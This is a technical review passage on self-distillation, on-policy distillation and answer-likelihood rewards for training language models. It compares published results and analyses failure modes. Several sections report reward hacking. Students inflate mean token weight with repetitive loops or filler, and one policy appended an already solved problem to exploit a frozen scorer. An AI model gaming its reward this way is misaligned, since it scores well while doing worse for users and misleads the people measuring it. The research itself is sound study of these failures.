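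Hübotter and colleagues compared self-distillation with GRPO, a widely used algorithm that here learns only from whether each attempt passes or fails. On 131 recent programming-contest problems, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with self-distillation and to 41.2% with GRPO. When they averaged the token rewards into one number per response, self-distillation still scored higher than GRPO, but by less, so both the content of the feedback and the token-by-token scoring helped. On science questions and tool use, where the copy saw a successful attempt instead of an error message, self-distillation scored 70.2% overall and GRPO 66.6%. GRPO did better on some of these tasks, including biology.

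The method also worked on problems that the copy couldn't solve. Hübotter and colleagues trained separately on each of nine problems that the base model almost never solved in 64 attempts. Within 2,750 attempts, self-distillation found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling and 35.6% for a conversation that kept the feedback in the prompt. On most of the hard problems they tried, the copy's initial accuracy was zero even with feedback, but its scores still identified bad steps well enough to improve the policy.

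The copy has to be good at using its prompt. Shenfeld and colleagues' method did worse than supervised fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but was four points ahead at 7 billion and seven at 14 billion. Hübotter and colleagues' method fell behind GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Feedback doesn't always help larger models either. On KernelBench, a set of tasks in writing fast code for graphics processors, *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) used a 120-billion-parameter model and got 26.3% with execution feedback in the copy's prompt and 30.4% without it. There was no sign of a benefit from feedback, though the size of the gap means little because the runs with feedback ranged from 18.8% to 35.6%.

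The student can also pick up habits that make sense only for the copy. In experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, the student sometimes began an answer with "Based on the text..." when it had no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the training loss stopped this, but the researchers call it a heuristic fix.

### When the copy knows the answer

A copy that has been given the solution assigns low probability to any expression of doubt, because it already has the answer. Suppose the student gives the word "Wait" a probability of 0.05 partway through its reasoning, and the copy gives it 0.002. The reward for writing "Wait" is then ln(0.002/0.05) ≈ −3.2, even if the student would have gone on to correct a real mistake.

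Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* They gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 maths problems with different amounts of help, and counted how often it used ten words that express doubt, such as "wait" and "maybe".

| Help in the prompt | Correct | Average length in tokens | Words of doubt |
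|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its chain of thought | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An earlier response written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution with its chain of thought | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Kim and colleagues then trained the same model with Hübotter and colleagues' method, showing the copy the full solution. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, fell by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly. Showing the copy only the solution without its chain of thought made the drop smaller but did not eliminate it. Accuracy also fell, from 54.8% to 20.2%, when they fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses written with the solution in view. Fine-tuning on 800 correct responses written without help left accuracy roughly unchanged, at 51.0%.

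Those responses differ in length as well as in how much doubt they express, so the loss might come from shorter reasoning in general. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) tried to isolate the effect of doubt by asking models to reason without expressing any, then fine-tuning them on 800 of the resulting correct responses. AIME 2024 scores fell from 13.3% to 6.7% for one model and from 16.7% to 3.3% for another. The test has 30 problems, so these are drops of two and four problems, which is weak evidence by itself.

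Some of the harm would occur even with a perfect copy, because the copy has information that the student lacks. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of self-distillation, connects this to the "imitation gap" from earlier work on learning from better-informed experts. Suppose there are two kinds of problem, with answers A and B, that the student can't tell apart at first. The student can answer immediately or check first. The copy is given the answer, so it assigns a probability of 0.98 to the right answer, 0.01 to the wrong one and 0.01 to checking. Minimising the average reverse KL over both kinds makes the student's probabilities proportional to the geometric mean of the copy's. The student therefore learns to guess without checking. It answers A or B with a probability of 0.476 each and checks only 4.8% of the time.

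Hübotter and colleagues, however, saw shorter responses and better accuracy together, partly because some expressions of doubt are padding. One of their GRPO-trained models wrote "Wait" 25 times on a chemistry question, stated that it was going in circles, and got the answer wrong. Kim and colleagues add that the chemistry data cover a narrow range of tasks, so the student can learn what the copy knows, whereas new maths problems require it to work out solutions itself. The starting model also matters, as the review reports that the same extra text harms reasoning models and helps instruction-tuned ones. Shenfeld and colleagues' medical run did improve a reasoning model, but it is only a partial exception because its demonstrations contained answers without reasoning and so revealed less.

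Much of the later work therefore studies what extra text to show the copy. According to the review, extra text is riskier the more it presupposes the solution. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) lists variants that include instructions to be concise and solutions chosen by majority vote among the model's own samples. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) adds summaries of the problem that the model writes itself. The model can produce majority votes and summaries without outside supervision, but they add no outside knowledge of the answer.

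### A copy with more fine-tuning

A log-ratio reward can also compare two stages of the same model's training. In *Self-Rewarding PPO*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned a pretrained model on demonstrations. They then used reinforcement learning to train a policy that started as the fine-tuned model. The reward for each response was its log-probability under the fine-tuned model minus its log-probability under the pretrained one. The prompts used for reinforcement learning need no reference answers.

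With a KL penalty of weight 0.2 towards the fine-tuned model, the optimal policy is six times as far from the pretrained model as the fine-tuned model is, in the same direction (λ = 6 in the earlier formula for log-ratio rewards). The actual runs presumably stopped well short of this. For Llama 3 8B, the learning rate was 200 times lower than in supervised fine-tuning.

The table gives the results for Mistral-7B. Each score except the one for maths is the average of two related measures.

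| Training | Instructions | Maths | Science | Chat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 2 passes over the data | 41.5 | 46.5 | 25.1 | 6.8 | 29.96 |
| Supervised, 6 passes | 37.4 | 29.0 | 23.1 | 7.4 | 24.22 |
| Supervised, then log-ratio reward | 44.5 | 46.9 | 25.4 | 12.9 | 32.43 |

Longer supervised training led to overfitting, which mainly hurt performance in maths. The log-ratio reward avoided this, although about nine tenths of its improvement over ordinary fine-tuning came from instruction following and chat. With Llama 3 8B, it raised accuracy on the instruction benchmark from 28.4% to 41.5%, compared with 31.1% using a reward model trained on human preferences. But on science questions answered with a chain of thought, the score fell from 25.7% to 18.3%.

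An AI judge produces the chat scores, and part of the gain probably comes from longer responses. In another experiment, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues added 9,000 GPT-4 responses to the fine-tuning data, on prompts similar to those used later for reinforcement learning. The log-ratio reward then raised the chat win rate from 16.2% to 21.2% for Mistral and from 14.3% to 23.5% for Llama. The benchmark's length-corrected win rates fell slightly, from 22.6% to 21.7% for Mistral and from 19.7% to 19.2% for Llama.

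A more obvious length problem appeared when they gave the reward token by token. Responses grew longer and their quality fell. Almost every token had a non-negative reward, so writing more increased the total, as expected mathematically for a policy that starts as a copy of the scorer. They fixed this by adding up the token rewards and giving the total at the end of the response. They argue that this removes the incentive to write too much, but their training used no discounting, so a response gets the same total either way. The change only affects how the algorithm assigns credit to individual tokens. It therefore probably weakens the pressure towards longer responses without removing it, which would fit the chat results.

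They also warn that the reward generalises poorly if the pretrained model is weak, the demonstrations are bad or the fine-tuning has overfitted. Each of these problems affects the comparison between the two models, which is the only source of the reward.

### Dense-Path REINFORCE

Li, Vu and colleagues use their log-ratio reward, with the halfway checkpoint as the second model, in a four-step training method called Dense-Path REINFORCE.

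1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on 100,000 demonstrations, and save both the halfway checkpoint and the final model.
2. Start the policy from the final model and let it respond to the same prompts.
3. Reward each token with its log-ratio between the final model and the checkpoint.
4. Add up the rewards from each token to the end of the response, and change that token's probability in proportion to the sum.

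They tested it on four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, for the full method and three variants. GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with those of the fine-tuned model it started from, so 50% means no change.

| Reward | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio, token by token | 62.5% | 55.2% | 60.7% | 58.9% |
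| Log-ratio, total at the end | 60.3% | 54.6% | 49.8% | 58.0% |
| Log-probability plus state values | 59.3% | 52.9% | 51.8% | 56.0% |
| Log-probability alone | 46.4% | 44.9% | 40.3% | 48.1% |

The plain likelihood reward in the last row made every model worse on this test, which Li, Vu and colleagues attribute to its bias towards short outputs. Subtracting the checkpoint's log-probability improved results by between 10 and 20 points. However, GPT-4o judged the outputs without a correction for length, and both the log-ratio and AI judges tend to favour longer responses, so part of the gap could come from a bias that the reward and the judge share.

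The third row is harder to explain. The paper's formula for this variant is the endogenous reward, which in theory should train the same policy as the plain log-probability, yet their results differed by 8 to 13 points. Noise in the updates or an implementation detail must have had a large effect, which is a reason to be careful about interpreting small differences between rewards from single training runs.

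Token-by-token rewards did better here, but they caused runaway output length in Zhang, Qiu and colleagues' experiments. The choice of second model may explain the difference. A halfway checkpoint is closer to the final model than the pretrained model is, so the average bonus per token is smaller. Li, Vu and colleagues found that the halfway checkpoint worked best. An early checkpoint made the rewards larger and noisier, and a late one was so similar to the final model that little signal remained.

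### The model's own confidence

A scorer that is a copy of the policy's starting model, with no extra prompt or second stage of training, has no information that the policy lacks. Li, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, using a frozen copy of the same model to compute the endogenous reward. Its average score on five maths benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. The gains ranged from 1.4 points on AIME 2024 to 10.7 on Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems.

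Their example suggests that some of the improvement came from less rambling. Before training, the model failed to solve the problem and drifted into nonsense and Python code. After training, it gave a short, clear solution. An unlikely digression lowers a response's log-probability, so the reward discourages rambling whether or not it favours correct reasoning. They compared the trained model only with the base model, so the result doesn't separate less rambling from better reasoning. In Karan and Du's tests of sharper sampling, lowering the temperature of the same model, without training, gave most of the improvement on MATH500.

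Other methods use the current policy to score its own outputs. Intuitor, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), rewards self-certainty, a measure of how far the model's next-token distributions are from uniform. Entropy minimisation rewards the policy for concentrating its probability on few tokens. Early in training, both improved performance on maths problems about as much as training with known answers did. *No Free Lunch* (2025), which compared several such rewards, found that accuracy rose at first but fell below its starting level in longer runs, and that instruction-tuned models gained little even at the start.

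Huang and colleagues' analysis of sharpening explains both why self-reward helps and why its benefits are limited. Self-reward brings out answers that the model already rates highly. It can't correct the model when its highest-rated answer is wrong, and in practice it can't reach an answer that the policy never samples. If the good response has a probability of one in a thousand, a batch of eight samples contains it 0.8% of the time. Outside information reduces this limitation. For example, the base model failed to solve one of Hübotter and colleagues' nine hardest problems in 2,750 samples, but training on error messages produced a solution after 321 attempts.

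### What freezing the scorer changes

The late collapse of confidence rewards follows from using a live scorer, one that changes along with the policy. Suppose the reward is the policy's own log-probability, with a KL penalty of weight β towards the starting model q. The objective is then

(1 − β) · Σ π(y) log π(y) + β · Σ π(y) log q(y)

For β above 1, the optimal policy is proportional to q^(β/(β − 1)). For β of 1 or less, the objective no longer favours variety, so the best policy always writes the starting model's most likely output. In the earlier example of three outputs with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, setting β = 1 raises the probability of the most likely output to 0.66 with a frozen scorer and to 1 with a live scorer.

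Developers usually set β far below 1, where the optimum for a frozen scorer is also close to collapse, so freezing mostly affects how training gets there. With a frozen scorer, the gap in reward between the most and least likely of the three outputs stays at 0.92 throughout training. With a live scorer, the reward depends on the policy's current probabilities, so the gap grows as the policy concentrates, reaching 2.8 when the two outputs have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.05.

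Copies with extra text in their prompts show a similar instability. In Hübotter and colleagues' tests on the programming problems, a live copy reached at most 36.1% before training diverged, while a copy frozen at the start reached 48.8%. A copy that followed the policy slowly, by averaging its weights over many updates, reached 49.3%. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that live copies were unstable and slow averages worked best. Their frozen copy was stable but clearly worse than the slow average.

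In Hübotter and colleagues' runs, the slow average shifted by only 1% at each update, so the starting weights still made up about 40% of it after 90 updates. This may be why it did only slightly better than the frozen copy. A frozen copy should constrain the student more in a longer run, because the student can't learn from improvements that the copy never receives. That constraint is useful when the copy's influence is harmful. In Kim and colleagues' maths experiments, a frozen copy did better than a moving one, presumably because a moving copy learns the student's overconfidence and reinforces it.

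Freezing the scorer brings a different risk, because its errors stay in place long enough for the policy to learn to exploit them. When Zhao and colleagues ran Intuitor with a frozen scorer, the policy began to append a second, already solved problem to its answers after about a hundred updates. The scorer assigned very high confidence to the extra text, so the reward rose while accuracy collapsed. The policy did not learn to do this with a live scorer.

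## Training on the token probabilities of a stronger model

In the original form of on-policy distillation, the scorer is a separate, usually stronger model called the teacher, rather than a copy of the student. It reads the same prompt as the student, with no extra text. One training step goes as follows.

1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
2. The frozen teacher scores every token the student wrote.
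3. The teacher's log-probability for each token, minus the student's, becomes that token's weight in the update.
4. The update makes tokens with positive weights more probable and tokens with negative weights less probable.

The average weight is the negative of the reverse KL divergence, so it stays below zero until the two models agree. Because every token has its own weight, the method doesn't need to compare several responses to the same prompt. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* that, for a fixed amount of computation, one response to each of many prompts works better than several responses to fewer prompts.

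*On-Policy Distillation* (2025), from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, shows the weights for a student's answer to a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero, because the ice melts, but the student treated the question as arithmetic. The most negative weights fell on the tokens that began the misleading phrases. The wrong final answer received no penalty, because it was entirely predictable from the reasoning before it. The teacher's probabilities thus rate each token as a continuation of what the student has already written, whether or not that text is good.

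The method dates from 2023. Conventional distillation trains a student on the teacher's text, so the student gets no practice in the situations its own mistakes create. According to *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), Gu and colleagues' MiniLLM used reinforcement learning to minimise the reverse KL divergence between student and teacher on the student's own text. Agarwal and colleagues minimised several kinds of divergence, token by token, on a mixture of the student's text and other text.

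### Cost, and use in released models

Thinking Machines Lab first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 prompts with responses from another reasoning model, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised its score to 70%. The lab extrapolated that reaching 70% with more fine-tuning instead would take about 2 million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much additional computation as distillation. The lower figure excludes the computation needed to generate the fine-tuning data, and the higher one includes it. Nobody ran the longer fine-tuning, so both figures depend on the trend continuing.

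The lab took the idea from the technical report on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Starting from a model that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, the Qwen team reached 67.6% with 17,920 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning and 74.4% with 1,800 GPU-hours of on-policy distillation.

In another experiment, Thinking Machines Lab trained a base model with reinforcement learning, then used the trained model as a teacher and distilled it into the original base model. Distillation matched the teacher with 7 to 10 times fewer updates than reinforcement learning and an estimated 50 to 100 times less computation. But reinforcement learning had to produce the teacher first, so the reduction applies to copying a strategy that another model has already found.

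The lab also used the method to restore some of the instruction-following ability that a model had lost in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat data raised its score on questions about the company from 18% to 36%, but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original Qwen3-8B then raised the instruction-following score to 83% and the score on company questions to 41%.

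The lab calls this reward "unhackable", because a low divergence always corresponds to behaviour that has high probability under the teacher, and is desirable in that sense. The argument holds for a student that reaches zero divergence over complete responses, since it writes exactly as the teacher does. It is weaker for a student that can't match the teacher, as a smaller model often can't. Suppose a real attempt at a problem runs to 500 tokens with an average log-ratio of −0.1, or −50 in total. If the student instead always writes a repetitive loop that the teacher would enter once in a million attempts, the loop adds about −14 at the start and almost nothing afterwards, because both models give the repetition high probability. That student would have a lower divergence than one that attempted the problem.

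The method is now common in training open-weight models. *Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 as models trained with it. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers often need to combine or recover skills from different stages of training, and that the method suits this because it can learn from several teachers with little compute. The paper also cites DeepSeek-V4's report as evidence that comparing the student and teacher over the whole vocabulary sometimes works better than comparing them only on the sampled token.

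### Token-level and sequence-level updates

Each token the student generates also becomes part of the context for every later token. So to minimise the divergence over complete responses, the update should weight each token by the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the response. Dense-Path REINFORCE sums its own log-ratios in the same way. Most on-policy distillation weights each token by its log-ratio alone.

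This token-level shortcut introduces a bias. Suppose both models give a probability of 0.5 to each of two tokens, but the log-ratios that follow the first token add up to −20 and those that follow the second add up to −2. The sequence-level update favours the second token because a smaller loss follows it, while the token-level update gives both tokens a weight of zero and so favours neither.

Token-level updates are less noisy than sequence-level ones. Fu and colleagues assume that log-ratios and gradients have fixed upper limits. For a response of T tokens, the token-level update is a sum of T limited terms, so its variance grows no faster than T². The sequence-level update multiplies a sum of T log-ratios by a sum of T gradients, which gives a bound that grows with T⁴. At 1,000 tokens, the sequence-level bound is a million times the token-level one. These bounds describe worst cases, but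 counting later log-ratios also made updates noisier in a toy task, where a small network learned to move a point along a line. When the researchers counted later log-ratios in full, the point often drifted off course. Thinking Machines Lab also tried counting later tokens and saw no improvement.

The shortcut also affects what kind of reward hacking to expect. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows that at any given point in a response, the average token-level update moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. Earlier tokens get no credit for leading to a point where the two models agree easily. Token-level training therefore gives the student no direct incentive to enter the loop described above, so the loops that do occur need another explanation.

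Training programs also treat the weight as a constant, although it contains the student's own log-probability, which changes with every update. This approximation is harmless for reverse KL but not for other divergences. *OPD+* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the omitted term averages to zero for reverse KL. It doesn't for forward KL, and the uncorrected forward-KL runs failed to improve on a starting average of 38.4% across three maths benchmarks. The corrected version reached 46.4%, compared with 49.0% for reverse KL. Part of reverse KL's apparent advantage may therefore come from errors in implementing the alternatives.

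### What the student gains

Cui and colleagues trained two students with the token-level method. The first was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. Its teacher was JustRL-1.5B, which other researchers had made from the same model by reinforcement learning. The second student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a pretrained model, and its teacher was Qwen3-4B. The table gives results on the 90 AIME problems from 2024 to 2026.

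| Model | Correct | Mean length in tokens | Hit the length limit | Severely repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL-1.5B (teacher) | 39.3% | 9,300 | 13.8% | 0% |
| Its student, before | 20.9% | 11,190 | 12.5% | 0% |
| Its student, after | 37.1% | 9,720 | 16.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B (teacher) | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Its student, before | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Its student, after | 5.4% | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% |

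JustRL's student nearly matched its teacher on single attempts, but its lead over the untrained model shrank with more attempts per problem and had disappeared by 256. Cui and colleagues found no problem that only the trained student could solve. They acknowledge that their check was one-sided. They drew 768 more responses from the untrained model for each problem that only the trained student had solved, but didn't give the trained student extra attempts at problems that only the untrained model had solved. Their final counts of 73 solvable problems before training and 65 after therefore exaggerate any loss. Wang, Wang and colleagues also saw the untrained model catch up with trained ones as they increased the number of attempts to as many as 1,024.

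So the student mostly becomes more reliable on problems it could already solve. It doesn't seem to do this by learning the teacher's answers. Yang, Tang and colleagues gave two possible teachers one attempt at each problem, then built one set of 7,000 problems that both had solved and another that both had failed. With JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, the student's average score over six benchmarks rose by 4.4 points after training on the solved problems and by 6.1 after training on the failed ones. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a larger model from the student's own family, training on either set brought no improvement.

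They suggest that the student learns where to keep several lines of reasoning open. To measure this, they correlated the student's and teacher's next-token entropies along the student's responses. The correlation rose during successful runs and soon levelled off in failed ones. They also altered one teacher's entropies to follow another's without changing which tokens it preferred. The successful teacher's entropy pattern was enough to improve the student.

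Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, propose two conditions for successful distillation. The teacher must reason in a way compatible with the student's, and it must have abilities that the student's own training didn't provide. To test the first, they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with two teachers of broadly similar accuracy. The teacher that initially shared more of the student's likely next tokens gave better results, and the gap remained even after the two runs reached a similar overlap. To test the second, they compared teachers from the same training pipeline as the student with versions given further reinforcement learning, which produced much larger gains.

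In another experiment, they used JustRL-1.5B as the student and its own weaker predecessor as the teacher, and the student lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. When they replaced the teacher with the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, which scored slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B, the student fell to about the same level. A teacher's benchmark score can therefore poorly predict its effect on the student, because the student learns the teacher's probabilities at each token, and these may differ little between a small model and a large one from the same pipeline.

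### How training collapses

The student trained on Qwen3-4B's token probabilities became more accurate but stopped finishing its responses, nearly all of which ran to the limit of 8,192 tokens. More than a third of the responses were severely repetitive, although the teacher almost never generated such text.

In *Demystifying OPD*, Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026) trained three pairs of models on maths problems. Accuracy rose at first for all three pairs. Then, within about 30 updates, nearly all responses began to hit the length limit, 30% to 60% ended in highly repetitive text, and accuracy fell sharply.

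Once a loop has started, the teacher's probabilities do little to stop it. Holtzman and colleagues found that repetition makes further repetition more probable, and this also applies to teachers. Yu and colleagues took loops from a student's responses and varied the number of repetitions. Sixteen repetitions reduced the divergence between student and teacher by a factor of 63, and when the teacher continued such a text, it kept the loop going 93% of the time. Over the training run, the share of responses with loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4%, and one response repeated "I hope it is correct" 149 times.

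Errors in reasoning cause a similar problem. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) reports that when the student's text already contained an error, distillation brought its next-token probabilities closer to the teacher's without making its answers more accurate. When Li, Zuo and colleagues had a teacher take over from the student partway through a response, accuracy rose by 37 percentage points if the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens, but by only 2 if it took over after 16,000. They used only responses longer than 16,000 tokens, which probably include many hopeless attempts. Still, when they varied the length limit during training, limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens worked best, while runs with limits of 10,000 and 15,000 became unstable late in training. In the 15,000-token run, the instability began at the end of responses and spread towards the start.

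Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, identified the end-of-text token as one reason the student stops ending its responses. They examined 200 token positions from a run with Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student and JustRL-1.5B as the teacher. At one position, the student had written its end-of-text token, which had a weight of −22.5, so the teacher rated it about six billion times less probable than the student did. The update strongly discourages the student from stopping in this way, but doesn't teach it to write the token the teacher would have written there, because the student almost never samples that token.

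That position accounted for 32% of the influence that the 200 positions had on one another. All positions share the same network, so a large update at one changes the probabilities at others. When Zhang, Liao and colleagues updated one position at a time, the token's probability nearly always moved in the direction of its weight, but it did so only about half the time in ordinary training, which updates many positions at once.

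Wang, Wang and colleagues describe two ways a student can raise its mean token weight by changing the length of its responses. In what they call endless exploration, the student follows a wrong solution with filler. If the solution has 500 tokens and their weights add to −100, the mean is −0.2, but 4,500 filler tokens with weights near zero raise it to about −0.02. In abrupt degeneration, the student writes a safe opening, such as a restatement of the problem, and stops before it reaches tokens that might have negative weights. In both cases, the mean weight rose while accuracy fell.

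Since each token is trained on its own weight, the filler can't directly raise the weights of the tokens before it. The effect probably comes from dividing by length. Cui and colleagues average over the tokens of each response before averaging over responses, and the formula that Luo and colleagues use does the same. A mistake in a response of 5,000 tokens then counts a tenth as much as the same mistake in a response of 500, so training does less to correct choices that lead to long responses. For tokens with positive weights, the averaging favours short responses instead. Dividing by a constant rather than by the response length would show how much of the problem comes from this averaging.

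### Repairs

Fu and colleagues identified three weaknesses while training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the probabilities of OpenThinker3-7B, a reasoning model. Most sampled tokens had negative weights, so the few with positive weights, often filler, had a large influence. The teacher's probabilities became unreliable when the student's text drifted from what the teacher would normally generate. The two models also sometimes split the same text into different tokens. For example, the student generated the tag that opens a chain of thought as three tokens, but the teacher's usual split was different, so it gave the first of them a low probability.

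They responded with three changes. They compared the two models' probabilities over the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position to make the updates less lopsided. They also stopped the student from sampling very unlikely tokens, which reduces drift, and left problematic special tokens out of the loss. The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks.

| Model or method | Average |
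|---|---|
| Student before training | 28.2% |
| Ordinary token-level distillation | 36.4% |
| The same, leaving out special tokens | 40.7% |
| Comparison over 32 tokens, with restricted sampling | 41.7% |
| Teacher | 56.0% |

The simplest change, leaving out special tokens, accounts for most of the improvement over ordinary distillation. The size of the gain is uncertain because about three quarters of it comes from five more correct answers on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The 32-token comparison scored 23.6% on that test and the ordinary method 21.6%, with 32 attempts per problem and the same restricted sampling. Without restricted sampling, the 32-token comparison did worse than the ordinary method. All versions scored far below the teacher.

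Other fixes limit extreme weights or supply tokens that the student fails to sample. Yu and colleagues found that the most negative 1% of tokens contributed nearly half of the total gradient. Their method replaces a weight a with 2(exp(a/2) − 1), which can't fall below −2, so a weight of −22.5 becomes about −2. It also directly raises the probability of tokens that the teacher strongly prefers. In their most mismatched teacher-student pair, ordinary distillation scored 6.9% and the full method scored 20.2%, while mean response length fell from 22,395 tokens to 7,294. The second change alone scored 18.3%, so the extreme penalties caused less of the problem than the missing tokens did.

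Wang, Wang and colleagues also found modest gains from limiting weights. With a 4-billion-parameter teacher, cutting off extreme weights raised the student's average score from 26.7% to 28.1%. With a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher, replacing each weight's size with ln(1 + size) worked better and raised the average from 28.1% to 30.4%.

Another approach is to fine-tune the student before distillation. Li, Zuo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 200,000 of Qwen3-4B's responses first, which gave higher accuracy and much steadier training. Thinking Machines Lab's successful maths run also began with extensive fine-tuning. The lab notes that fine-tuning gives the student access to new tokens, while reverse KL mainly selects among those it already uses. Luo and colleagues instead kept complete, good solutions in every batch and added a KL penalty towards a reference model, which prevented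 the collapse in their runs.

### A biased reward or a mismatch?

Cui and colleagues regard the collapse as reward hacking. Before any training, they sorted the students' responses into ten equal groups by mean weight. With JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, responses in the higher-weight groups were shorter and more often correct. With Qwen3-4B, accuracy stayed near zero in every group, while length and repetition increased with weight. The preference for bad responses was therefore present before training began. During training, the student learned that preference thoroughly, and the loss fell as smoothly as in the successful run.

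They then excluded responses that hit the length limit from the loss, keeping the same teacher and student. Average accuracy on AIME and AMC 2023, an easier competition, rose from 10.2% to 13.2%, although only about a tenth of the sampled responses still contributed to training by the end of the filtering. The gain was 2.6 points with a 30-billion-parameter teacher and 0.5 points with an 8-billion-parameter one.

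A loop can have a higher mean weight than ordinary text even if the teacher doesn't favour it. Both models give repeated tokens high probability, so the log-ratios for those tokens are near zero, while the average for ordinary text is negative. Weights near zero change the student very little. Luo and colleagues' measurements are stronger evidence of bias, because repetitive tokens had average weights four to nine times as large as those of other tokens. This suggests that the teacher gave the loop's continuation a higher probability than the student did, in which case each update reinforced the loop.

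Li, Zuo and colleagues and Zhang, Liao and colleagues place more emphasis on the mismatch between teacher and student. A mismatched student rarely samples what the teacher prefers, so training mostly suppresses the student's existing habits without replacing them. In Li, Zuo and colleagues' tests, a teacher that failed to improve its student still gave correct responses a higher mean weight than incorrect ones in 75% of comparisons, against 73% for a successful teacher. This shows that training can fail without a biased reward. It isn't direct evidence about the collapse into loops, because the student only failed to improve and its teacher came from the same model family.

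Changing the student gives better evidence of a mismatch between teacher and student. In Cui and colleagues' comparison, training on Qwen3-4B's probabilities made the pretrained student collapse, but a fine-tuned version of it reached 16.4% without collapsing. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that a 4-billion-parameter teacher gave higher mean weights to incorrect responses from the pretrained Qwen3-1.7B-Base than to correct ones. The same teacher was the best they tried for the post-trained Qwen3-1.7B. A teacher's bias therefore depends on which model wrote the text it scores, so the mismatch is more likely the underlying cause, and the biased scores are one of the ways it does harm.

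The existing repairs can't show whether the collapse comes from a biased reward or from the mismatch between student and teacher. Fine-tuning the student first reduces the mismatch but also removes most of the loops from its samples. Leaving out overlong responses removes the loops along with the text least familiar to the teacher. A cleaner test would use a copy of the student as the teacher, fine-tuned to be overconfident about repeated text but agreeing with the student almost everywhere. If a biased reward is enough to cause collapse, this pair should collapse too. The opposite test would keep the original pair and leave the loops in the training data, but supply the teacher's preferred token wherever the two models disagree most, starting with the end of the text. If the student then learned to stop, the mismatch would be the cause.

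## Training on the likelihood of a known answer

In the training methods described so far, the scorer rates text the policy wrote, so the policy can raise its reward by writing text that is easier to predict. A reference-answer reward instead measures how probable a known good answer is given the policy's reasoning, and the policy can't change that answer.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, describe the simplest version, VeriFree, which uses the plain probability of the reference answer as the reward. When the reference answer is joined to the model's reasoning, a tokenizer can merge the last character of the reasoning with the first character of the answer, so the same reasoning may split into different tokens depending on what follows. To avoid this, they cut the reasoning one character before the end of the tag that opens the answer,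 a point that no token in the vocabulary spans. Training was unstable when they cut at the end of the tag.

Write x for the prompt, z for the reasoning and a* for the reference answer. When the policy computes its own reward R, the update follows

average over z of [ R(z) · ∇log π(z|x) + ∇R(z) ]

where ∇ stands for the change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest. The first term makes well-rewarded reasoning more probable. The second trains the policy to predict the reference answer from whatever reasoning it has just written, which is a form of supervised fine-tuning. If R is the probability of the answer, this term has a weight of π(a*|x,z), so it matters little after reasoning that points elsewhere. If R is the log-probability, the weight is always 1.

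Zhou and colleagues argue that a constant weight could train the policy to disregard its own reasoning. In their example, the reasoning concludes that there are 7 apples when the right answer is 6, but a log-probability reward still trains the policy to write "6" after that reasoning.

### Five ways to combine the token probabilities

Let p₁ to p_T be the probabilities of the reference answer's tokens. The table compares two chains of thought, one that gives every token a probability of 0.60 and a better one that gives every token 0.63. The last two columns show how much more reward the better one earns.

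| Reward | Formula | 3-token answer | 200-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | p₁ · p₂ · … · p_T | 0.034 | 7 × 10⁻⁴¹ |
| Mean token probability | (p₁ + … + p_T) / T | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Log-probability | log p₁ + … + log p_T | 0.15 | 9.8 |
| Per-token log-probability | (log p₁ + … + log p_T) / T | 0.049 | 0.049 |

With 200 tokens, the better reasoning makes the answer about 17,000 times as probable. This raises the log-probability by 9.8 but barely changes the plain probability, which stays close to zero. When the plain probability is the reward, the second term of the update is also close to zero, because that probability is its weight. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation would in principle restore the difference, but probabilities this small are near the limit of what 32-bit arithmetic can represent.

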